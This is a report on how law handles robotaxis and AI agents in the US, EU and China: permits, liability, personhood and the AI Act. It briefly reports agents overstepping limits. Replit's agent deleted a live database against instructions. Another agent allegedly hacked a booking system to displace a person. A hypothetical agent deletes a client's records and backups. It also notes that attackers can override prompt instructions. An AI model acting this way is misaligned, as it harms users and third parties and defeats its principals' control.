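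The notice carries no fine. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a ticket for a few hundred dollars would not mean much to a big company, and that keeping score might be enough to motivate it. Koopman is probably right, as long as somebody acts on the score. A software fault can repeat the same violation across a fleet, while a human driver who runs red lights endangers one street at a time. A pattern of notices would give the DMV grounds to restrict the permit.

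Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area during a fire or a shooting, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The closure rule resembles a trading firm's kill switch, except that an outside official can trigger it and the cars keep running elsewhere.

### Federal and UN rules in late 2026

No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA's binding standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The agency intervenes after that, through investigations and recalls. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption from standards written for cars with human drivers. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that NHTSA granted the first such exemption for commercial robotaxis in 2026.

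The government is removing some of these assumptions from the standards. In June it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). This is easy to defend, because a brake pedal that no passenger is supposed to press adds little safety. Replacing the driver's test is harder. NHTSA is preparing to ask for comments on minimum standards of driving competence. According to the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, NHTSA would assess competence through objective and repeatable tests. The Department of Transportation's national strategy of September 2026 mentions this work but imposes no duties.

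States therefore still decide who may operate. All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) reported in November that Virginia had no specific law on testing or deployment, and that a group of legislators had recommended a phased pilot under the state's DMV. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for Congress to create a voluntary federal pilot that would override state laws, and for compulsory safety management systems. A single set of rules would save companies much paperwork, but in the Cruise case a state regulator stopped the service almost a year before the federal penalty.

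A regulation from the United Nations forum on vehicle rules has covered Level 3 systems on motorways since 2021, first at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 130 km/h. In countries that apply it, including Germany and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The forum's broader global regulation on automated driving dates from 2026, and Fischer notes that NHTSA has helped to shape it. The United States would still have to write that regulation into its own rules, and it wants other countries to recognise its system of self-certification.

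### Roads, permits and reports

A robotaxi company operates on public roads, where police, passengers and passers-by can see what its cars do. It also needs a fleet, depots and staff near its customers, so it cannot run the service from abroad, and a suspended permit is hard to evade. Uber could take its self-driving cars out of California in 2016 because it was only testing them and could do that elsewhere, but a company that sells robotaxi rides in a city has to satisfy the regulator there.

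Mandatory reporting matters because the company holds most of the evidence. Cruise had the video, and the injured woman could hardly have explained what the software was doing. Cruise's omission was discovered partly because the several agencies it dealt with compared what they knew. An online shop that receives a bad order from a software agent sees only its own part of the transaction, and in most places the agent's deployer does not need a permit, so it cannot lose one for withholding the rest.

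## Who owns an agent and who pays for its harm, 2017 to 2026

Few firms need a permit to deploy a software agent, so the law usually applies to them only when someone seeks compensation for harm. The agent cannot pay, because it cannot own anything. Its developer owns the software, customers use it under a licence, and whatever it buys or earns normally belongs to the person it acts for. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced machines might one day be legally responsible for the harm they cause.

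### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123. Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and it covered only machines with at least some physical form, so it would not have applied to a program that makes purchases.

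In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics argued in an open letter to the Commission that no existing kind of legal personality would suit a robot. They said that a robot with the legal status of a human being would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, while one with the status of a company or trust would still need humans to direct and represent it. They also accused Parliament of overrating what even the best robots could do, and partly blamed science fiction for this.

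The argument about models is weaker than it looks, because a legislature could create a legal status with only a few capacities, such as holding an insurance policy and being sued, and could require a human representative. Companies are legal persons even though they cannot vote or marry.

Supporters of electronic persons argued that the idea would help accident victims. An accident can have several causes even when nobody was careless, and the victim may then have nobody to sue. If the robot had its own insured fund, the victim would have one obvious defendant, and the developer, deployer and owner could settle among themselves who should pay into the fund.

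But the fund would contain only what humans put into it. A company could give its robot the legal minimum, let it take risks and leave the victims with an empty account. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this in a 2017 article on the legal personality of machines. A legislature can also get victims the same money by requiring insurance, as most countries do for cars, without creating a new kind of person. Software raises a further problem, which Allen and Widdison noted in 1996, because someone must decide which copy of a program is the "person". Together, these objections seem decisive for present-day agents.

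Some scholars want to give agents legal duties without personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose that agents for high-stakes work should refuse illegal actions even when these would advance their principals' goals. This is a design rule, and a human or a company would still have to pay for the harm when the design failed.

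Parliament changed its position in October 2020, stating in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. It recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. Operators of other systems would pay unless they could show they were not at fault. Neither group could avoid liability by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, a rule that California adopted five years later.

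### American states rule out AI persons

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2024, Utah banned government bodies from granting or recognising such personhood. Utah's list includes plants, bodies of water and the weather, which suggests that legislators were thinking about lawsuits on behalf of lakes at least as much as about software.

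Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, managing companies, and owning property, including bank accounts and intellectual property. The people or organisations responsible for an AI system would own anything it produced or acquired and bear the blame for any harm it caused. Developers could be liable for defects. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it by 31 December 2026, when the session ends.

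The Idaho and Utah laws change little in practice, since American courts do not treat software as a legal person. They mainly stop a judge from becoming the first to treat it as one. The property clause in Ohio's bill would settle who owns an agent's earnings, though ordinary property law would usually lead to the same result.

Company law may offer a way around the bans. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under American rules on limited liability companies, a founder could set up a company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions and then leave. The company would own the property and the program would control it. Idaho's law does not cover this arrangement, because the legal person is the company, but Ohio's ban on AI managers might cover it.

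### Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

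In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia small-claims tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

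The decision binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave information. Air Canada also defended itself badly, because it did not produce the relevant part of its contract. But lawyers now cite the case widely because few tribunals had heard a company try to blame its software.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 (Srinivasan, 2026), bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It does not create a new right to sue, so a plaintiff must still find an existing claim that fits. Companies also keep their best defences, and Baker McKenzie note that a defendant can still argue that somebody else was partly at fault. Srinivasan objects that the statute assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, whereas harm may come from several agents interacting.

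Courts may also use agency law against the company that supplies the software. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue a claim that Workday, which sold AI screening tools to employers, had acted as their agent (Mobley v. Workday, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*). Under that theory, the agent is Workday, a company that can pay damages, rather than its software.

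### Europe drops one directive and adopts another

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws together. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over somebody's carelessness. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the victim proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

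The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The old directive, from 1985, left unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's machine or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and so are the makers of defective components, who could include the developer of the model inside an agent.

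A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts judging this must consider the product's ability to go on learning after it is sold. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by blaming a later change that came from its own update. In most countries, it can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so unpredictability may return as a defence.

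The directive also requires courts to presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This restores part of what the withdrawn proposal offered, but for fewer kinds of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive does not compensate a shopper whose agent overspends or a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects.

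Incidents involving agents have revived the argument over liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed liability gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who argues for a renewed European approach. One gap concerns harm during testing, before a product is on the market.

### An agent deletes a client's records

Suppose a bookkeeping firm stores its clients' files online and uses an agent to organize them. The firm bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a large AI developer's model. An employee tells the agent to free up space by removing duplicates. The agent deletes seven years of a restaurant's invoices and payroll records, along with the backups, and the restaurant spends $40,000 reconstructing the records for a tax audit.

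In a similar accident in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while working on a project for the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin restored it.

The restaurant's easiest claim is against the bookkeeping firm for breach of contract. If the firm promised to keep the records safe, it hardly matters whether a program or a clerk deleted them. But the contract may cap damages at a year's fees, and the restaurant has no contract with the vendor or the model's developer.

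Agency law also places responsibility on the bookkeeping firm. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of that law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the deletion is the firm's own act. UETA similarly attributes an electronic agent's contracts to its user. According to Baker McKenzie, the practical questions are what permissions, credentials and instructions a company gave its agent. A firm that let the agent delete backups will struggle to argue that the agent exceeded its authority by deleting them.

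The restaurant would do better still if the court treated the agent as an employee. Employers must pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. But software has no legal duty of care, so it cannot be careless in law, and the employer may not be liable for its actions. A court could get around this by asking whether a human clerk would have been careless to delete the files, but it is uncertain whether judges will do so.

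To win a negligence claim, the restaurant must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. The claim against the bookkeeping firm is fairly strong, because it let a program permanently delete originals and backups without confirmation. The developer will reply that nobody could have foreseen that an instruction to remove duplicates would cause this loss.

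*Law at the Speed of AI* has a good answer to a developer who claims that it could not foresee the harm. The law generally asks whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. After Replit's agent deleted a user's data, a company can hardly claim that such a loss was unforeseeable. The answer is weaker when an agent does something of a new kind, because the first victims will find it harder than later ones to show that the harm was foreseeable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class.

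*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* proposes making it easier for victims to establish that a developer owed them a duty of care. Courts would recognise the duty by category, without a detailed inquiry into what the developer could foresee. They would still examine the facts when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote. The paper argues that opaque and unpredictable behaviour results from developers' choices rather than being inherent in advanced AI, since developers often prefer accuracy and efficiency to systems that people can interpret. This is only partly right, because developers do not yet know how to make a highly capable model fully predictable. But they do choose when to release it, so it is still reasonable to make them bear some of the risk.

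This proposal would not help the restaurant, because it covers only personal injury. American courts also often reject negligence claims against strangers for purely financial loss, so the restaurant could lose on that ground even if the developer had predicted the deletion exactly.

Cause is also hard to prove. The model may have misread the instruction, the vendor may have described the deletion tool badly, or the employee may have worded the request carelessly. Running the agent again may not reproduce the error, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Each company holds part of the evidence and has a reason to blame the others. The European think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem and adds that it is hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. AB 316 leaves defences about causation intact, so it does not solve this problem.

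Someone harmed by an agent could bring a product liability claim directly against the vendor and the developer. US law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product, and the limit on financial losses often applies to these claims too. The vendor might also be liable for failing to warn about the risk. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit expects that negligence may come to dominate product cases about agents, because courts can adapt it to varied facts.

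Under the new European directive, the restaurant would recover nothing, because it is a business and used the data for work. If the client were a retired couple who had lost household papers and family photographs through the same mistake by the same software, they could claim the restoration cost from the vendor, and perhaps from the model's developer. The bookkeeping firm would not be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the agent, but the couple could still sue it under their contract.

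If deployers were strictly liable, the bookkeeping firm would have to pay. The restaurant would still need to prove that the agent, not an employee or a hacker, deleted the files, but it would not need to know why. Strict liability would matter most to victims who have no contract with the deployer, such as the person who lost a place in the fitness class.

*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could discourage the use of agents unless companies have practical ways to manage and insure the risk. An article in Lawfare adds that some AI creates benefits, such as fewer road accidents, that its developers and users cannot turn into income. If they must pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, they may develop too little of this AI. The argument is serious for self-driving cars but much weaker for an agent that tidies files, since most of that agent's benefit goes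 to the firm that pays for it.

### Herbosch, Lee and the model developer

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, should be repaired rather than replaced. According to The Regulatory Review, Herbosch finds distinctive problems only with AI systems that are complex or that benefit third parties. One repair would be to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. American law already makes manufacturers pay for such defects, like the one bottle in a million that explodes, however careful they were. Herbosch also compares proving cause to the same problem in medical malpractice, where courts often have to decide whether a doctor's mistake or the illness caused the harm.

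The comparison with medicine is helpful because it shows that courts can decide cases without certainty about the mechanism. They use expert witnesses, and some award damages for a lost chance of recovery. But hospitals keep detailed records, and doctors broadly agree on what ordinary care looks like. Most agents do not yet have comparable records or an agreed standard of care. The proposal about training data is useful in fewer cases, because the restaurant would have to connect one deletion to particular flaws in an enormous body of text. It would suit a case in which a developer had trained an agent on bad examples of the task that went wrong.

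Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, considers current agency law inadequate. She calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent while it is supposedly working for its user. The Regulatory Review explains that developers fit none of agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Lee would adapt duties such as loyalty to account for these shadow principals.

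In Riedl and Desai's example of a disloyal shopping agent, Lee's duty of loyalty would forbid the deployer's hidden deal with a seller even if the product worked exactly as designed. A claim for a defect might not cover that deal. The duty would do little for the restaurant, because the agent deleted its records by mistake and did not favour anyone. Lee's proposal therefore complements Herbosch's more than it competes with it.

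Neither proposal makes it easy to sue the developer of the underlying model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, December 2026) says that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for these developers. In the deletion case, the developer is hard to sue because it has no contract with the restaurant, its terms probably limit what it owes the vendor, and it can blame the vendor's instructions and the firm's permissions. Some of that protection is fair, since the developer did not know that anyone would connect its model to a bookkeeper's backups. But if the same fault in the model causes deletions at hundreds of firms, only the developer can fix it, and perhaps only the developer can see the pattern.

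The question is urgent in the United States because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. California's November suit against OpenAI will partly test whether it does, but a restaurant doesn't have a state's resources to pursue a developer.

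### China's highest court requires fault

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinion on Lawfully Trying Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued on 7 September, gives Chinese judges 24 articles of guidance. China has no general AI statute, so the opinion interprets existing law. Under article 3, a person who causes harm with AI is liable only if at fault, unless a statute imposes strict liability or presumes fault. Judges must consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it carried, and what precautions the developer and provider took or could have taken. For users, they must consider how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

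Physical AI products come under stricter rules in China than generative AI. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang explained in *Legal Daily* (2026) that products such as self-driving cars fall under product liability, which does not require the manufacturer to be at fault. A household robot would presumably be treated the same way. Courts decide whether a product was defective by considering its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had. Sun justifies the distinction on the grounds that generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone.

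That reasoning suits chatbots better than agents. A program that deletes a hospital's records could do far more damage than a robot vacuum cleaner, yet a victim would probably have to prove fault for the program but not for the vacuum cleaner. The European directive avoids this inconsistency by treating both as products, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, so the hospital could not use it to claim for the deleted records.

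The fault rule can protect a provider, as a recent judgment shows. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university. It had promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken, and the user sued. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the provider was not liable because it had used the industry's common methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court also held that the chatbot was not a legal person and could not make a binding promise of its own. Air Canada lost on similar facts partly because its chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which customers could reasonably expect it to get right.

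The Chinese court did more to address unequal access to evidence. Liu (2026) reported in *China Youth Daily* that a developer that denies copyright infringement must provide evidence about its training data and how its model works, because outsiders cannot get it. Under a broader rule, if anyone who holds documents or electronic data refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence is unfavourable to the holder. Cheng (2026), in the *Beijing News*, considers unequal access to evidence the greatest difficulty in AI disputes and thinks the rule's value will depend on how courts apply it.

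In the deletion case, this would make the vendor disclose its logs, but it would not help if the vendor had never kept any. Srinivasan wants legislators to require systems that make agents' actions traceable, and a bill by US Senator Mark Warner would make consumer agents keep records of what they do.

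## How the EU's AI Act applies to agents, 2021 to 2026

Liability rules mostly apply after an agent has caused harm. The European Union also sets conditions in advance for some automated decisions and some AI products. Its restriction on automated decisions predates agents built on language models.

### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly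 consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. Data protection authorities say that a token approval does not count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By that reasoning, if an agent ranks 400 job applicants and recruiters open only ten of the applications, the agent has probably made the decision about the other 390.

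Companies and public bodies cannot avoid liability under data protection law by blaming their software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London, describes a Dutch tax authority system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. In February 2026, Spain's regulator issued guidance applying the same principle to agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

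Article 22 covers only decisions about people. An agent that deletes a client's invoices or buys the wrong kettle does not make one.

### What the AI Act covers, and when

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, when few people used agents.

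The Act applies to any "AI system", meaning a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An ordinary payroll program therefore falls outside the Act, although it probably counts as an "electronic agent" in American law. The Act does not define an agent, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that the existing definitions are enough to cover agents.

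A developer's or deployer's duties depend on the system's category. The Act bans a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation and some social scoring. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside testing under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others are intended for certain uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit and policing. Disclosure duties apply to systems that interact with people or generate content, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act imposes almost no duties for AI systems outside these categories.

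The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have begun, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The main dates are now as follows.

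| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models; most disclosure duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
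| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### One program, two classes

Suppose a developer sells a program that reads documents, searches databases, fills in forms and sends email. One customer sets it up to book travel, and another to screen job applicants.

Both versions are AI systems. They don't normally do anything the Act bans, but either could. The travel version would break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities if it used an elderly customer's confusion to sell them financially ruinous extras. The recruitment version would break the ban on emotion recognition at work if it inferred applicants' feelings from video interviews.

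Annex III does not list travel booking, so the travel version is not high-risk, however much money it can spend. If it calls a hotel, its developer must still ensure that the clerk knows the caller is an AI, unless that is obvious. Nannini and colleagues would extend disclosure to everyone whose interests an agent affects, including a person whose account it changes through another company's software. The Act's text does not clearly require this, because the disclosure duty applies to systems meant to interact directly with people.

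Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. An exception for narrow procedural tasks might cover an agent that only schedules interviews. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal data is profiling. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants this way is therefore high-risk, and Article 22 of the GDPR also applies if nobody properly reviews its rejections.

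There is good reason to treat software that books travel differently from software that screens applicants, because a traveller will notice a ticket to the wrong city, while an applicant may never find out that a program rejected them because of their age. But Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers only the security of software like the travel-booking kind, and that general product safety law probably excludes software that is not part of a physical product. No EU rule therefore requires the developer of travel-booking software to show in advance that it is safe in normal use. The new Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a traveller with a worthless ticket must rely on contract and consumer law.

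### Oversight, records and accuracy

From December 2027, Article 14 will require the developer of the recruitment version to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The person in charge must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, which resembles the complacency that investigators found in the Uber crash.

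*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls these requirements naive, because an agent may act too fast for anyone to follow and there may be no safe state to return it to, for example once it has sent a rejection email. The criticism is right about stop buttons, but Article 14 leaves room for other controls. Nannini and colleagues suggest that an agent should wait for confirmation before an irreversible action if reviewing it afterwards would leave too much risk. The recruitment agent could rank all the applicants overnight and hold the rejections until a recruiter had looked at them, although this would give up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

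Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that developers must design oversight measures but deployers need not implement them. That seems too strong, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. It also lets deployers decide how to implement the developer's oversight measures, which makes little sense unless they are supposed to implement them.

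Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Such logs would have helped the restaurant whose records an agent deleted, but the Act would not have required them because bookkeeping is not a high-risk use.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is easy to measure when a program labels photographs, but Gardhouse and colleagues observe that many tasks given to agents have no single correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Choosing job applicants raises a similar problem, because a developer can measure how often the agent agrees with recruiters, but the recruiters may be biased.

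Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy only of high-risk AI systems, which leaves out many agents that handle money. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Article 15 would not have applied to either shop, however well it defined accuracy, because selling snacks is not a high-risk use.

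Nannini and colleagues recommend setting security limits outside the model. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is only text, which the model may ignore or an attacker may override. If an agent summarises email, the developer should connect it only to functions that read messages, so that it cannot send or delete them. The same method would have protected the restaurant's backups.

An agent can also change after its developer has assessed it. Choosing among tools that the developer has tested is normal behaviour, but an agent that builds up a memory over months, or finds new ways to combine its tools, may do things that nobody assessed. A change that the developer did not plan for counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that developers cannot lawfully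 sell high-risk agents in the EU if they cannot trace such changes. This is a persuasive reading of what the Act will require, because a developer who cannot tell whether an agent has changed cannot show that the old assessment still holds. But it was premature to call it the current legal position, as they did in April 2026, because the high-risk duties had not begun to apply.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

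The Act puts most high-risk duties on the "provider", normally the developer. Under Article 25 another company takes over that role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, gives the example of someone connecting a program that summarises documents to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants.

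An employer could turn another developer's AI system into a high-risk one in an afternoon, without writing any code. The employer would then take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system complies. The Digital Omnibus requires the original developer to help by sharing documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access for tests. The developer is exempt if it clearly specified that customers should not turn the system into a high-risk one.

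That gives developers of general office agents a reason to forbid recruitment in their terms of service. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would limit this tactic. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its developer consistently excluded high-risk uses, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough if the developer's other materials suggested such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This approach is sensible because the developer knows far more about the agent than an employer who typed one request. But it could also make many ordinary assistants high-risk if their developers advertise them as able to do any office job.

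Recruitment agents do not need a regulator's approval. Their providers assess them and decide which category they belong to. A 2023 study of 106 AI uses, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, found that nearly 40% could not be clearly classified. The study used an earlier draft of the Act, so the share may be lower now.

### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

Most agents run on a general-purpose model from another company. The model's developer must document it, publish a summary of its training data, follow EU copyright law and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, and it notes that the model's autonomy or use of tools can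 be decisive.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also test models with the tools an agent would have, which suits agents better than most of the Act does. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

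The code is weaker against misuse that unfolds slowly. A filter can block a single request for instructions to make a weapon, but an attacker can divide a plan into tasks that each look harmless. Gardhouse and colleagues also fault the Act for placing few duties on deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. Their criticism is fair for careless deployers, but a malicious deployer would ignore the extra duties. The model's developer is better placed to stop a malicious deployer because it can cut off access.

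Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn or recalled, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Act exempts some research and testing before release, lawyers disagree about how far it covers accidents inside a laboratory.

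The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The Digital Omnibus also makes the office responsible for agents whose developer built the underlying model. The Slovenian regulator AKOS mentions exceptions to this rule in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. National authorities supervise most other agents. Two otherwise identical recruitment agents could therefore have different regulators if one developer built its own model and the other used another company's.

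The AI Office had about 125 employees in six units in late 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its senior technical jobs paid $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 30 employees working almost entirely on the risks of agents and paid engineers up to $340,000. The comparison with METR is slightly unfair because the code makes developers arrange most of the testing, and the office mainly has to check it. But checking an evaluation takes much the same expertise as running one, and the office cannot easily hire experts at the salaries it pays.

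Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned about unequal access. People who can afford good agents and know how to use them may gain a further advantage at work and in education, and agents may perform worse in some languages. The Act's measures on this are mostly encouragement, such as voluntary codes and easier compliance for small companies. This is a real omission but an unsurprising one, because a law that keeps unsafe products off the market has few ways to widen access to safe ones. Its compliance costs may also make safe products more expensive.

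### Responsibility for unexpected acts

If the recruitment agent starts rejecting everyone who took a career break, although nobody told it to, the employer's position depends on which law applies, according to the Queen Mary study. The GDPR requires an organisation that controls personal data to achieve results, such as fair processing, so the software's unexpected behaviour is no excuse. Most of a deployer's duties under the AI Act require it to take care, so the employer must monitor the agent but does not have to guarantee that it will do no harm. Reed and colleagues identify one absolute duty, to suspend the system once there is reason to think it may be dangerous.

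In practice the difference is smaller, because data protection regulators seldom impose heavy penalties on an organisation with good controls for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues also notice a perverse incentive to monitor agents as little as possible. An employer that monitors its agent closely will discover the bias and have to act, and its records may then prove that it broke several laws at once, whereas an employer that barely monitors its agent can say it did not know. Compulsory logs reduce this advantage, but only if somebody reads them.

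The study's main objection is that the law holds deployers responsible for risks they may be unable to see or control. It proposes extending each industry's rules to AI suppliers, requiring more information sharing, and supervising agents while they run, probably with other AI systems. Until better measures exist, its suggested standard is that an agent perform at least as well as a person in the same job. Microsoft funded the study, but the main proposal hardly favours the company, since duties on AI suppliers would apply to it too.

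Courts would easily understand the human standard, but it is too lenient for mistakes that software repeats, since a biased agent may reject the same people everywhere they apply.

### Is the Act flexible enough?

Defenders of the Act see its lack of a definition of agents as an advantage. Nannini and colleagues say that legislators avoided describing particular technologies so they would not have to keep updating the law. The recruitment example supports them, since Annex III covered software that ranks applicants before language models could do the job, and it will cover whatever replaces those models. According to the European Commission (2025), the Commission can adjust the threshold for systemic risk and must review the list of high-risk uses every year. It can also issue guidelines on how existing duties apply to agents.

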